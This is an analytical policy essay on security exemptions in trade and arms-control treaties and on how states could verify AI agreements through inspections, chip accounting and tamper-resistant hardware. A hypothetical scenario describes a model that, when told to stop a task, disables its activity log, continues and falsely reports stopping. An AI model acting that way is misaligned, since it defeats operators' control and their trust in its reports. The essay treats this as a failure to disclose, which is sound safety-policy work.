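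### What the words "it considers" cover

That clause is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. It has been widely copied, and *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) presents it alongside several clauses based on it.

Article XXI(b) lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but the action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

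Article XXI(a) lets a state withhold "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests" and, unlike Article XXI(b), does not list the situations in which it applies. An AI treaty that required incident reports would need a clause like this more than one like Article XXI(b), because a report is information. But the leading rulings are about Article XXI(b), so they are only an indirect guide to how a court would treat a government that withheld a warning.

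Lawyers have read "which it considers" in three ways. On the narrowest reading, a state decides only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. The widest lets it decide whether an emergency exists, so a government could call a fall in steel prices an emergency and no panel could overrule it.

### Two cases at the International Court of Justice

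In the early 1980s the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's ports, and in May 1985 it imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that some of these acts broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. That treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, but it did not contain the words "it considers".

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) concluded that it could judge necessity for itself, because the two countries' 1956 treaty exempted "necessary" measures, whereas the GATT exempts measures a state "considers necessary". It found that neither the US mining of Nicaraguan ports nor the US trade embargo had been necessary. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A new Nicaraguan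 government dropped the claim for compensation in 1991.

Nicaragua had also complained about the embargo under the GATT. The United States accepted a panel there only on condition that the panel would not examine why it had invoked Article XXI, and the panel made no finding on whether the embargo was lawful. The embargo had been found to breach the other treaty, but the difference in wording only partly explains the two outcomes, because the GATT panel never interpreted Article XXI.

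*Djibouti v. France* (2008) is closer to the problem of withheld AI warnings, because it concerned information. Bernard Borrel, a French judge, died in Djibouti in 1995, and Djibouti later asked France for its investigation file. A legal assistance treaty let France refuse if it considered handing over the file likely to harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained material from the intelligence services.

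The ICJ held that France had to exercise its discretion to refuse Djibouti's request in good faith, and that the court could check whether it had. France's reason for refusing was one the treaty allowed. The court also accepted that France could not send only part of the file, because intelligence material appeared throughout it. But France breached the treaty, which required reasons for any refusal, by telling Djibouti only that it was refusing. The court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy and did not order France to hand over anything.

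An AI treaty could copy this duty to give reasons with little loss of secrecy. A government that wrote "we are withholding an incident report because it would expose an intelligence source" would not reveal the source, but other states would learn that an incident had occurred. The case also shows the duty's limits, since the ruling came nearly two and a half years after Djibouti went to the court and did not get Djibouti the file.

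### How trade panels divide the decision

No panel interpreted Article XXI until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). After its conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Goods had to detour through Belarus, and some could not cross Russia at all. When Ukraine complained, Russia answered that it alone could judge its security, and that the panel should only record that Russia had invoked the exception. Its lawyers described the emergency only indirectly, through a "hypothetical question" about unrest across a neighbour's border, to avoid introducing information "that Russia cannot disclose".

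The panel rejected the widest reading of "it considers" because the three listed situations are meant to limit a state's discretion, and they would not do so if the state could decide for itself whether they existed. The drafting history supported this conclusion. In 1947 the American delegate had warned that an exception for any measure relating to security would permit "anything under the sun". But the same delegate thought that nobody could deny a state at war the right to determine its own security interests, and the panel also let states determine those interests, within limits.

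| Issue | Who decides | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Yes; the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith | Its hints about border security were "minimally satisfactory" |
| Could the measures plausibly protect them? | The panel, by a low standard | Yes |
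| Were the measures necessary? | The state | Not reviewed |

The panel held that an emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. An ordinary political or economic quarrel does not count. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely the government has to explain which interests it is protecting.

Russia won, and neither side appealed. When WTO members adopted the report in April 2019, Russia, Ukraine, the European Union, Canada and Mexico all welcomed at least part of its reasoning. The United States called it seriously flawed and objected that the panel had built a defence that Russia never offered. The objection has some force. The panel could accept a few hints from Russia because the conflict was public knowledge. If a defence ministry hid a failed AI test, a court would have no public facts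 to rely on and would have to demand more from the government or take its word.

*Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) showed that a state can fail even the low standard of plausibility. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing the programmes of beIN, a Qatari sports company. The Saudi authorities did nothing to stop the piracy and made it impossible for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers.

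The panel accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client was a plausible part of ending all contact with Qatar. It rejected the same justification for not prosecuting beoutQ, because a prosecution would not have required contact with Qataris. BeoutQ's piracy also harmed rights holders elsewhere, such as European football leagues, which had sent the Saudi authorities evidence. Saudi Arabia appealed, which stopped members from adopting the report. The two countries later restored relations, and Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022.

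By the same reasoning, a government in a crisis might plausibly stop talking to its rival about AI, but it would have a harder time explaining why it had also not warned hospitals in uninvolved countries about a dangerous flaw.

### The American refusal

In 2018 the United States put extra duties of 25% on some steel and 10% on some aluminium, and defended them as security measures. Panels ruled on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey on 9 December 2022. Kobayashi explains in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* that the panel in the Chinese case held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that the situation the United States relied on was not serious enough. The panel read Article XXI much as the earlier panels had, without expressly relying on them. According to Third World Network, the panels recommended that the United States bring the duties into line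 with the GATT.

The office of the US Trade Representative announced the same day that the United States did not intend to remove the duties and would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (USTR, 2022). The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had been blocking appointments. The appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*.

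Twelve days after the steel rulings, another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labeled as coming from China. It found that tension over Hong Kong's autonomy, though real, was not grave enough to be an emergency. USTR (2022) rejected that ruling too.

A government that cannot get a ruling enforced may retaliate instead. China answered the US steel duties with duties of its own, and in 2023 a panel found that these broke WTO rules. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* notes that this was the first American win in the series of disputes. USTR welcomed the result but, in the same statement, denied that the WTO could review security measures.

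The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), circulated in March, proposes changing the law through an official interpretation of Article XXI. Each member would decide both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed situations exists, and a panel would simply "note the invocation". This is the widest reading of the article and very nearly the one Russia asked for in 2019.

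The paper's main practical argument is that litigation over security is futile, since no government will drop a measure it believes it needs. The record gives this some support. Russia won its case, Saudi Arabia settled after a diplomatic reconciliation, and the United States kept its duties, so none of these rulings ended a security measure. The rulings may still affect what governments are willing to call a security measure. The 2019 panel observed that most earlier uses of the emergency clause had involved armed conflict or acute international crisis, though no panel had yet ruled on one.

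Governments that want an unreviewable exemption can write one explicitly. In the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, a footnote requires tribunals to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Article XXI of the GATT has no such footnote, which suggests that the phrase "it considers" does not have that effect on its own. The United States would answer that the footnote only spells out what the words already meant.

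The Biden administration had paired a similar proposal with a remedy. Under its December 2024 paper, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a country hurt by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim. This kind of claim alleges that a measure deprived a country of benefits it expected, whether or not the measure broke a rule. The country could then rebalance, for example by raising its own tariffs, without anyone judging the other side's security needs. According to the post, it is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this.

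Rebalancing suits trade, where each side can estimate its losses in money, but it would work badly for AI warnings. If one state withheld a report and its partners withheld theirs in response, everyone would have fewer warnings.

Change does not look close, since an official interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of WTO members, and a two-day General Council meeting in 2026 ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The United States has blocked the selection of Appellate Body members 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. If an AI agreement relied on court review, the United States, one of the two leading AI powers, could be expected to obstruct it in the same way. China's position is less clear. In the 2019 case, it argued that the panel could review Russia's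 claim but should use extreme caution.

### Ways to limit an exemption without a strong court

Drafters can also narrow an exemption through its terms.

A closed list of grounds limits how far an exemption reaches. The United States could not justify its steel duties under the GATT's security exemption because they fit none of the listed grounds. The 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada dropped the list, so a party can apply whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement that includes China and Japan, kept the list but added the protection of critical public infrastructure, such as power and communications. In an AI treaty, that ground could cover a great deal, because so much infrastructure will run on AI.

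For incident reports, it would make more sense for an exemption to list the kinds of information a state may withhold, such as locations, intelligence sources and the performance of weapons, than the situations in which the exemption applies. A model can fail when there is no emergency, and the need to hide a missile battery's location does not depend on one.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services requires members to inform a WTO council of their security measures "to the fullest extent possible", and again when the measures end. This duty does not cover decisions to withhold information, which an AI treaty would need to cover. However, a rival notified of each decision would learn that the government had found a fault and roughly when. Governments could instead declare every six months how many reports they had withheld and on which grounds. These declarations would reveal whether a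 state was withholding everything, but they would come too late to warn anyone about a particular fault.

**Review by cleared experts.** International courts are poorly placed to make governments reveal secrets. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain refused to give the ICJ certain orders, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against it. Experts with security clearances could have a narrower job than a judge, deciding only whether a fault can be described without revealing the secret. They would need to understand the model but not the threat. A joint group might work between allies, but rival governments would probably each accept only their own experts, and the other side would see those experts' conclusion without the evidence.

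**Expiry dates.** A treaty could let a state withhold a description of a fault in a widely used model for, say, 30 days, and require a fresh decision after that. The main reason for secrecy often disappears once the state has repaired its own copy. Under US rules published in 2017, officials who decide to keep a software flaw secret must already reconsider the decision every year, but a year is far too long for a fault in a widely used model.

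Of these limits, requiring a state to give reasons for an exemption and setting an expiry date seems to offer the best balance of benefit and burden. Neither requires showing secrets to foreigners, and together they require an official to decide to withhold information, and defend that decision, more than once. They do little against a government that is willing to lie.

### Leaving the treaty altogether

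Arms-control treaties usually let a state withdraw rather than giving it a general security exemption. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, a party may withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events.

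The decision to withdraw is as self-judging as anything in the GATT, but the state has to announce it publicly, give reasons and lose the treaty's benefits. That makes withdrawal harder to abuse quietly than an exemption. The notice period also gives other governments time to respond, if they can agree on a response. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. The other parties have never formally settled whether North Korea left lawfully, and the Security Council did not punish it for leaving.

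For AI incidents, a withdrawal clause is useful mainly as reassurance. A cautious defence ministry may accept narrower exemptions if it knows its government can leave the treaty. But no state would leave a treaty to avoid filing one report, so the clause cannot replace an exemption for particular secrets. Leaving also would not cancel a report that was already due, because under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, withdrawal does not normally affect obligations that arose while the state was still a party.

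### One failure under four wordings

Suppose a company licenses one model to hospitals in ten countries to manage patient records, and to a defence ministry to manage supplies. During a test at the ministry, an operator tells the model to stop a task. The model switches off the software that logs its actions, carries on, and reports that it has stopped. The ministry's government belongs to the treaty imagined earlier, whose Article 5 requires a report within three days of any serious failure, which in this example includes a failure in testing.

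The government has information about both the fault and the setting in which it occurred. Foreign hospitals need only the information about the fault, which covers the version of the model, what it did and what triggered it. They don't need to know which base, network or supplies were involved.

> This Agreement does not apply to activities related to national security or defence.

The ministry's test is a defence activity, so the government does not have to disclose anything, not even that it has withheld something. If the company later reproduces the failure while checking the version it sells to hospitals, that work has a civilian purpose and the government must report the result. If the treaty treated research as the Council of Europe's convention does, the government could not easily claim that the company's work is exempt research, because hospitals already use the model. But the wording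 gives the ministry a reason not to tell the company about the failure, or to have it repair the model under a secret defence contract and call the repair a defence activity too.

> This Agreement does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security or defence.

Hospitals use the model, so on a plain reading the exemption does not apply and the government must report. It may have to describe the setting, because nothing in this clause protects particular details. The ministry would reply that its copy is a separate system used only for defence, because it runs on a closed network with its own adjustments. If that argument succeeds, the government does not have to report anything. Drafters could prevent this by defining a system to include every copy built on the same underlying model, but they would then need another clause to protect the setting.

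> A Party may depart from Article 5 where it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests.

Here the duty to report applies until the government decides otherwise. The government could keep the setting secret for as long as it liked. It could also make a reasonable case for hiding the fault at first, since an enemy who knew how to trigger the fault might use it against the ministry's own copy. A court following the 2019 panel would ask only whether silence could plausibly protect the country. Once the ministry had repaired or abandoned the model, that would be hard to argue, and the government would have to report the fault. But unless the treaty also required notice, no other party would know there was anything to take to court.

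> This Agreement does not apply to the use of AI systems for national security or defence. Article 5 nevertheless applies to safety incidents involving those systems, but a Party may withhold any detail of where or for what purpose it uses them.

Under this wording, the government must report the fault within three days but may leave out the setting. It does not have to explain how it uses AI in its supply system or let anyone inspect the system. The term "safety incident" is the weak point, because the ministry could say that a test that hurt nobody was not an incident. The treaty would therefore have to define the term to include dangerous behaviour in tests.

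| Wording | If the ministry finds the failure | If the company finds it in the hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| Activities "related to" security | Nothing | The fault |
| Systems "exclusively" for security | The fault and perhaps the setting, or nothing if its copy is a separate system | The fault |
| What a state "considers necessary" | The fault, unless the state decides in good faith to withhold it | The same, but silence is harder to justify |
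| Exempt use, reportable incidents | The fault, without the setting | The fault |

An exemption that covers use but not incidents gives other states the most reliable warning and protects the details that armed forces care about most. Its main drawback is that three days may be too short to repair the ministry's copy before an enemy's government receives the report along with every other government. Drafters could allow a brief, fixed delay while the state installs a repair, which would be easier to police than an open-ended right to decide.

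None of this would satisfy an intelligence agency that hoped to exploit the fault in other countries' systems. Its government would probably either insist on the words "it considers" or sign the treaty and keep the test secret. If it kept the test secret, the other parties would learn of it only through a leak, from their own spies, or by running into the same failure.

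## What can be checked without exposing secrets

If a defence ministry hid a failed AI test, other governments would struggle to prove it without inspecting the ministry, and no army wants foreign inspectors reading its files. Negotiators on chemical and nuclear weapons faced the same problem decades ago and wrote rules that let a host show inspectors that a particular thing is absent while keeping almost everything else hidden.

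### How inspectors would search a military base for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and does not exempt armies. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends a team. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the procedure.

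Suppose a country suspects its neighbour of making nerve agent at a military laboratory that is really developing a secret rocket fuel. To request an inspection, the country must give the site's coordinates and explain its concern. The neighbour learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives. Neither country's nationals may serve on the team, though the accusing country can name an observer.

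The host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. It can propose a wider boundary than the one in the request. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's boundary is used. Meanwhile, the inspectors can sample air and soil just outside the boundary. The host must let them inside the originally requested boundary within 108 hours of their entry into the country.

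Managed access governs what inspectors see there. The host may take "such measures as are necessary to protect national security", which include removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals and the substances they break down into. The laboratory could therefore cover its mixing equipment and let inspectors take a wipe sample from the bench. Their analyser would show whether the sample contained nerve agent, without revealing anything about the rocket fuel.

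On a large base, the host can ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings instead of searching them all. If they choose 10 out of 50 at random, they have a one-in-five chance of entering the building that matters if there is only one, and about an even chance of entering at least one if there are three.

Managed access is much narrower than the security exemptions in trade law, because a host that covers an item must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look from the doorway. The host also may not use national security to conceal a violation. The laboratory remains subject to the treaty, and the host withholds only details that inspectors do not need.

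The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets separate rules for handling the information afterwards. Inspectors may not record things they notice by chance that are unrelated to compliance. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the job. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. If someone leaks a secret, the Director-General can impose penalties and, in serious cases, waive the person's legal immunity. But the organisation is not liable, so a state whose secret gets out may get little redress beyond the leaker's punishment.

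According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no party has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. Members have instead asked for ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating. However, the United States has accused other parties of violations without requesting an inspection, which suggests that governments are also reluctant to do so. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may prompt a request to inspect its own bases.

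An unused procedure is also hard to keep ready. By the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not named an entry point for inspectors, and the OPCW had no record of usable radio frequencies for 107 parties. Inspectors normally serve for at most seven years, so the organisation keeps losing people it has trained. In 2024, members agreed to let it rehire some.

Managed access would need changes before it could work for AI. Inspectors can search for nerve agent while a site's computers are logged off, but in an AI inspection the computers hold most of the evidence. Nerve agent residues can also outlast a delay of four and a half days, while a deleted computer file may leave no trace. Inspectors who arrived after an accusation might learn very little, so an AI agreement would probably depend on continuous, automated records.

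### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, which has nuclear weapons, to accept these inspections. But since 1967 the country's policy has been to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspections, except those it excludes for security reasons.

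After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up a Model Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear activities and accept short-notice visits. The American version took effect on 6 January 2009. *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains that the United States accepted the full model text but added two clauses. One excludes cases where the protocol would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to related locations or information. The other allows managed access for the same activities. The United States can therefore exclude a building entirely, or let inspectors in and cover whatever is secret.

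Although the national security exclusion does not contain the words "it considers", *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department analysis sent to the Senate, holds that the United States has "sole discretion" to decide which activities qualify. The department or agency concerned makes the decision alone. Lawyers dispute this kind of implicit self-judgment in trade cases, but it has caused little trouble here. According to the State Department, the IAEA knows and accepts that the United States will keep some nuclear material and activities undeclared.

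Under American regulations published by eCFR, the host team at a site under managed access must remove papers and cover equipment where necessary, much as under the chemical rules. If this prevents inspectors from doing their job, the team must make every reasonable effort to offer another way. This duty does not apply at excluded sites. Under the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*, the United States also bars nationals of countries it designates as sponsors of terrorism from entering to carry out these inspections.

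Unlike challenge inspections, IAEA inspections of American nuclear facilities have a long record. White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, counted about 300 facilities on the list of sites open to inspection in 2017. The IAEA had carried out more than 700 inspections since 1981, at only about 20 of these facilities. The list leaves out any site with direct national security significance, so these figures don't show how much the exclusion covers.

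From 1994 the United States let inspectors into some vaults in its nuclear weapons complex that stored plutonium and highly enriched uranium it no longer needed for defence, including vaults at Rocky Flats in Colorado and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. Inspectors could check the material in a vault without touring the rest of the site. An army could similarly open one hall of an AI data centre and keep the others closed, provided that inspectors could tell that the halls were not being used together.

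Short-notice visits, known as complementary access, are common in the rest of the world. The IAEA made 183 of them in 2018, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with as little as two hours', according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to host one. According to the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace, the British and French protocols allow such visits on somewhat limited terms, while the Chinese and Russian protocols do not provide for them.

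The American exclusion does little damage because the protocol's purpose, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), is to help the IAEA develop better tools for use in countries without nuclear weapons. It was never meant to find out whether the United States makes them. The protocol also showed those countries that American companies would bear the same burden. The State Department says the American signature persuaded many of them to accept the protocol early. According to NRC, the protocol was in force in 133 countries by the end of 2018.

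That record supports the case for leaving national security out of AI agreements, since an exclusion brought a powerful state in and others followed. But the State Department had an interest in promoting the treaty, and the comparison applies only to an AI agreement with a similar purpose. If the United States and China promised not to train models above a certain size, each would mainly want to know about the other's secret sites, which an exclusion like the American one would hide.

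### Six ways to check how a state uses its chips

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and the closest equivalent for AI is to account for the work that chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this task into four questions. Did the state train and run its declared models as it says? Do those models, with their data and code, have the properties that the rules require? Does the state account for all the work done in its known data centres? Does it have hidden data centres, or scattered chips that together amount to one?

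An exemption for military sites mainly affects the third question, because other parties know a data centre exists but cannot account for its work. The fourth question remains even if a treaty has no exemption.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and a weakness in one would matter less if others were in place. The information a host would expose depends largely on what each layer measures.

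| Layer | What it observes | What a host might expose | How it can fail | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what a chip did | Models, data and code, if protection fails | An insecure chip or untrustworthy supplier | Basic versions common, but not proven against states |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same, if the tap leaks | Data that cannot be matched to the declared work | Needs suitable taps and a way to analyse their data |
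| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals | How busy a site is, and when | Estimates too rough to reveal a discrepancy | Needs sensors, trusted computers and better models |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Unrelated secrets, if the scope is loose | Too few insiders, or very loyal ones | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What staff answer | Unrelated secrets, if questions stray | Undetected lies | Could start soon |
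| National intelligence | What spies and satellites collect | Whatever they find; the host has no say | Evidence that other states cannot check | Already available |

The three technical layers are meant to let inspectors get answers without seeing the underlying data. A mutually approved program might examine a model inside a sealed machine and report only that it passed a required test, just as the chemical analyser reports only whether listed substances are present. Secrecy then depends on the machine, and a flaw in it could leak a military model without the owner noticing, whereas a failed cover over a piece of equipment is visible.

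Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every technical problem they found, but they expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. They also limited their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it does not cover small models such as those in air-defence software.

The verification layers that rely on people are the most ready, but military secrecy weakens them the most. Staff in a secret programme have passed loyalty checks and usually face prison for talking. A whistleblower programme would need a legal way for them to speak to an inspector about only one kind of violation. The protection from prosecution in MIRI's draft treaty is one example. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anyone's permission, but they can rarely show it to other countries.

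### Trading access for technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied how governments could check one another's AI work when a state is determined to cheat. They concluded that the "vast majority" of the approaches they studied would need years of research. They remained hopeful because physical inspection can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who cannot trust a remote signal from a chip can count the chips at the data centre in person.

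When Scher and Thiergart wrote, a government that wanted strong checks soon would have had to let inspectors in. Otherwise, it would have had to wait for technology that could replace their visits. Civilian data centres could accept such visits more easily than military ones. An intelligence service needs the technology because it does not want inspectors on site.

Counting chips is the simplest check. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, recording the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. They would see how many chips the army has and where, but no models or data. Another option is to have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server, which shows roughly where it is. This might reveal only a general location, which a defence ministry would prefer. But the method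 fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, and the chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

A verifier who knows where chips are still does not know what they are computing. Under "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a register of its computing jobs and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A verifier checks the register by repeating some of the declared jobs on separate computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the entry is probably true. Scher and Thiergart call such computers a "tall order". The requirement is even stricter for an intelligence agency, because repeating a job means loading its code, and perhaps intercepted messages, onto a machine that a rival has helped to secure.

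The agency could, however, leave some jobs off the register and count them against an agreed allowance of unexplained chip-hours. The exemption would then cover an amount of computing, and inspectors would not need to know what the agency used it for.

Limits on the links between chips require even less of the host. Developers train a large model by spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data. A group of chips running a finished text model needs to exchange much less data with the outside. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link out. The slow links would carry questions and answers but not enough data for efficient training across many groups.

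Inspectors could check these links without reading any code. They would count the chips and see how the cables run, and they would have to return or leave monitoring equipment to make sure nothing changed. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a link that is too slow for training this year may be fast enough later.

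These methods check how much computing a state uses for training. Checking what a model can do is harder. Sealed machines could let two governments run an agreed test on a model while hiding the model from one and the details of the test from the other. But someone would still have to show that the tested model is the one in use, and testing is still immature. If a treaty banned any model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, the test could miss such a model even if the sealed machine worked perfectly.

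### Building hardware that rivals would trust

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put several of these checks into a device attached to each AI chip. The device's "guarantee processor" would monitor the chip from inside a protective enclosure. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the owner declared. In some designs, the enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

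Like the sealed machine, the device would have access to a great deal of information but is supposed to report very little. An army would have to believe that it reports nothing else, and a rival that its reports are true. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial security chips could satisfy both. Companies design these chips for lower stakes and often rush them to market. Governments also suspect one another of planting weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

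Rivals could design the device together and make each side justify every choice. Alternatively, each chip could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if they disagree. A weakness in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese processor had it too. The second processor would raise the cost of the guarantee hardware, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The blocs could also build protective enclosures for each other's chips, because each would want the other's chips to be hard to tamper with.

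Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc build the guarantee processor for the other, since a hidden flaw might let the builder restrict the other's chips. Armed forces would probably worry about this even with a joint design. A processor that only reports what a chip has done might leak a secret, but one that can also stop the chip might disable a command system in a war, so a military would have good reason to insist on the reporting-only version. For processors that can stop chips, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

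Rivals would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose, among other safeguards, that inspectors take one in every thousand finished devices for detailed testing. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. That chance would be above 99% for 5,000 compromised devices but only about 10% for 100. The sample therefore works much better against secret training, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model, which may need only one compromised device.

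None of this would cover chips made without the device. Governments would have to register those chips, add the device to them later or wait for them to wear out. Military networks would probably be the last to receive hardware that a rival had helped to design.

### How much computing an exemption can cover

A defence ministry might let inspectors count its chips but refuse any check on how it uses them. Whether other governments can accept that depends on how many chips the ministry has.

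Take a country with 100,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, and the whole stock could therefore perform:

> 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty bans training that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. With all its chips, the country could reach that threshold in about 28.9 days. If 10% of the chips are in an exempt facility, that facility would take ten times as long, or about 289 days. In general, the number of days is 28.9 divided by the exempt share of chips.

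| Exempt share | Exempt chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,894 (about eight years) |
| 5% | 5,000 | 579 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 289 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 145 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 58 |

To be sure that the facility could not reach the threshold within a year, the other parties could allow an exemption of at most 7.9%, or roughly 7,900 chips. For two years, the limit is about 4%.

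This limit should not be a percentage, though, because a country with more chips could then exempt more of them. With a 10% limit, a country with a million chips could exempt 100,000 and reach the threshold in 29 days. A treaty should instead cap exempt chips by number and speed, and apply the cap to all of a state's exempt sites combined, since separate data centres may be able to train one model together.

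The right cap on chips also depends on the threshold. MIRI's draft sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which 79 chips could reach in a year, or about 32 at the higher speeds the draft assumes. A threshold that low leaves almost no room for an exempt data centre. Better training methods would also require a lower cap. At the threefold yearly improvement used in MIRI's draft, the cap of 7,900 chips would have to fall to about 2,600 after one year to give the same protection.

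Measurement errors use up the same allowance. If inspectors could account for the other sites' work only to within 5% of the country's total computing power, in the worst case the state could use that 5% as well as its 10% exemption and reach 10²⁶ operations in 193 days instead of 289. Better monitoring of civilian data centres would leave room for a larger military exemption, so defence ministries have some reason to support it.

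Under a cap of this size, an intelligence agency could still run AI models on a large scale, but it could not train a very large one quickly. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, about three-quarters of a word. Even at 4% of their full speed, 7,900 chips running such a model could produce about a million words a second.

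If the ministry needed more chips, it could accept the limits on links described above. At the speeds assumed here, a group of 128 chips working alone would take about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A facility could hold many such groups, as long as inspectors were confident that the groups could not train a model together. This seems the most promising arrangement for a military site, because the ministry would show inspectors its cables but keep its models, data and purposes secret.

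The calculation assumes that the facility trains a model from scratch. Adapting a company's finished model may take very little computation, and no cap on training can rule that out. The cap addresses the fear that a state will secretly build a much stronger system, but it does little to limit what the state does with existing systems.

### Checking whether a state has reported a failure

A duty to warn other governments is harder to verify than a limit on training. In the earlier example, a ministry found that a model used in foreign hospitals had switched off its own activity log and then lied about stopping a task. The test that revealed this might have run on one chip for a few minutes. Inspectors who counted chips, measured power use and examined cables would have seen nothing unusual.

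Security features in the chip might record which model ran and when, but those records would not show outsiders that an operator had told the model to stop. To learn that, outsiders would need to read the exchange, which could also reveal the supplies and the base. A treaty could instead require the ministry to keep sealed test records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and let security-cleared inspectors from its own country compare a sample of them with the reports the ministry had sent abroad. Allies might accept those inspectors' findings, but a rival probably would not.

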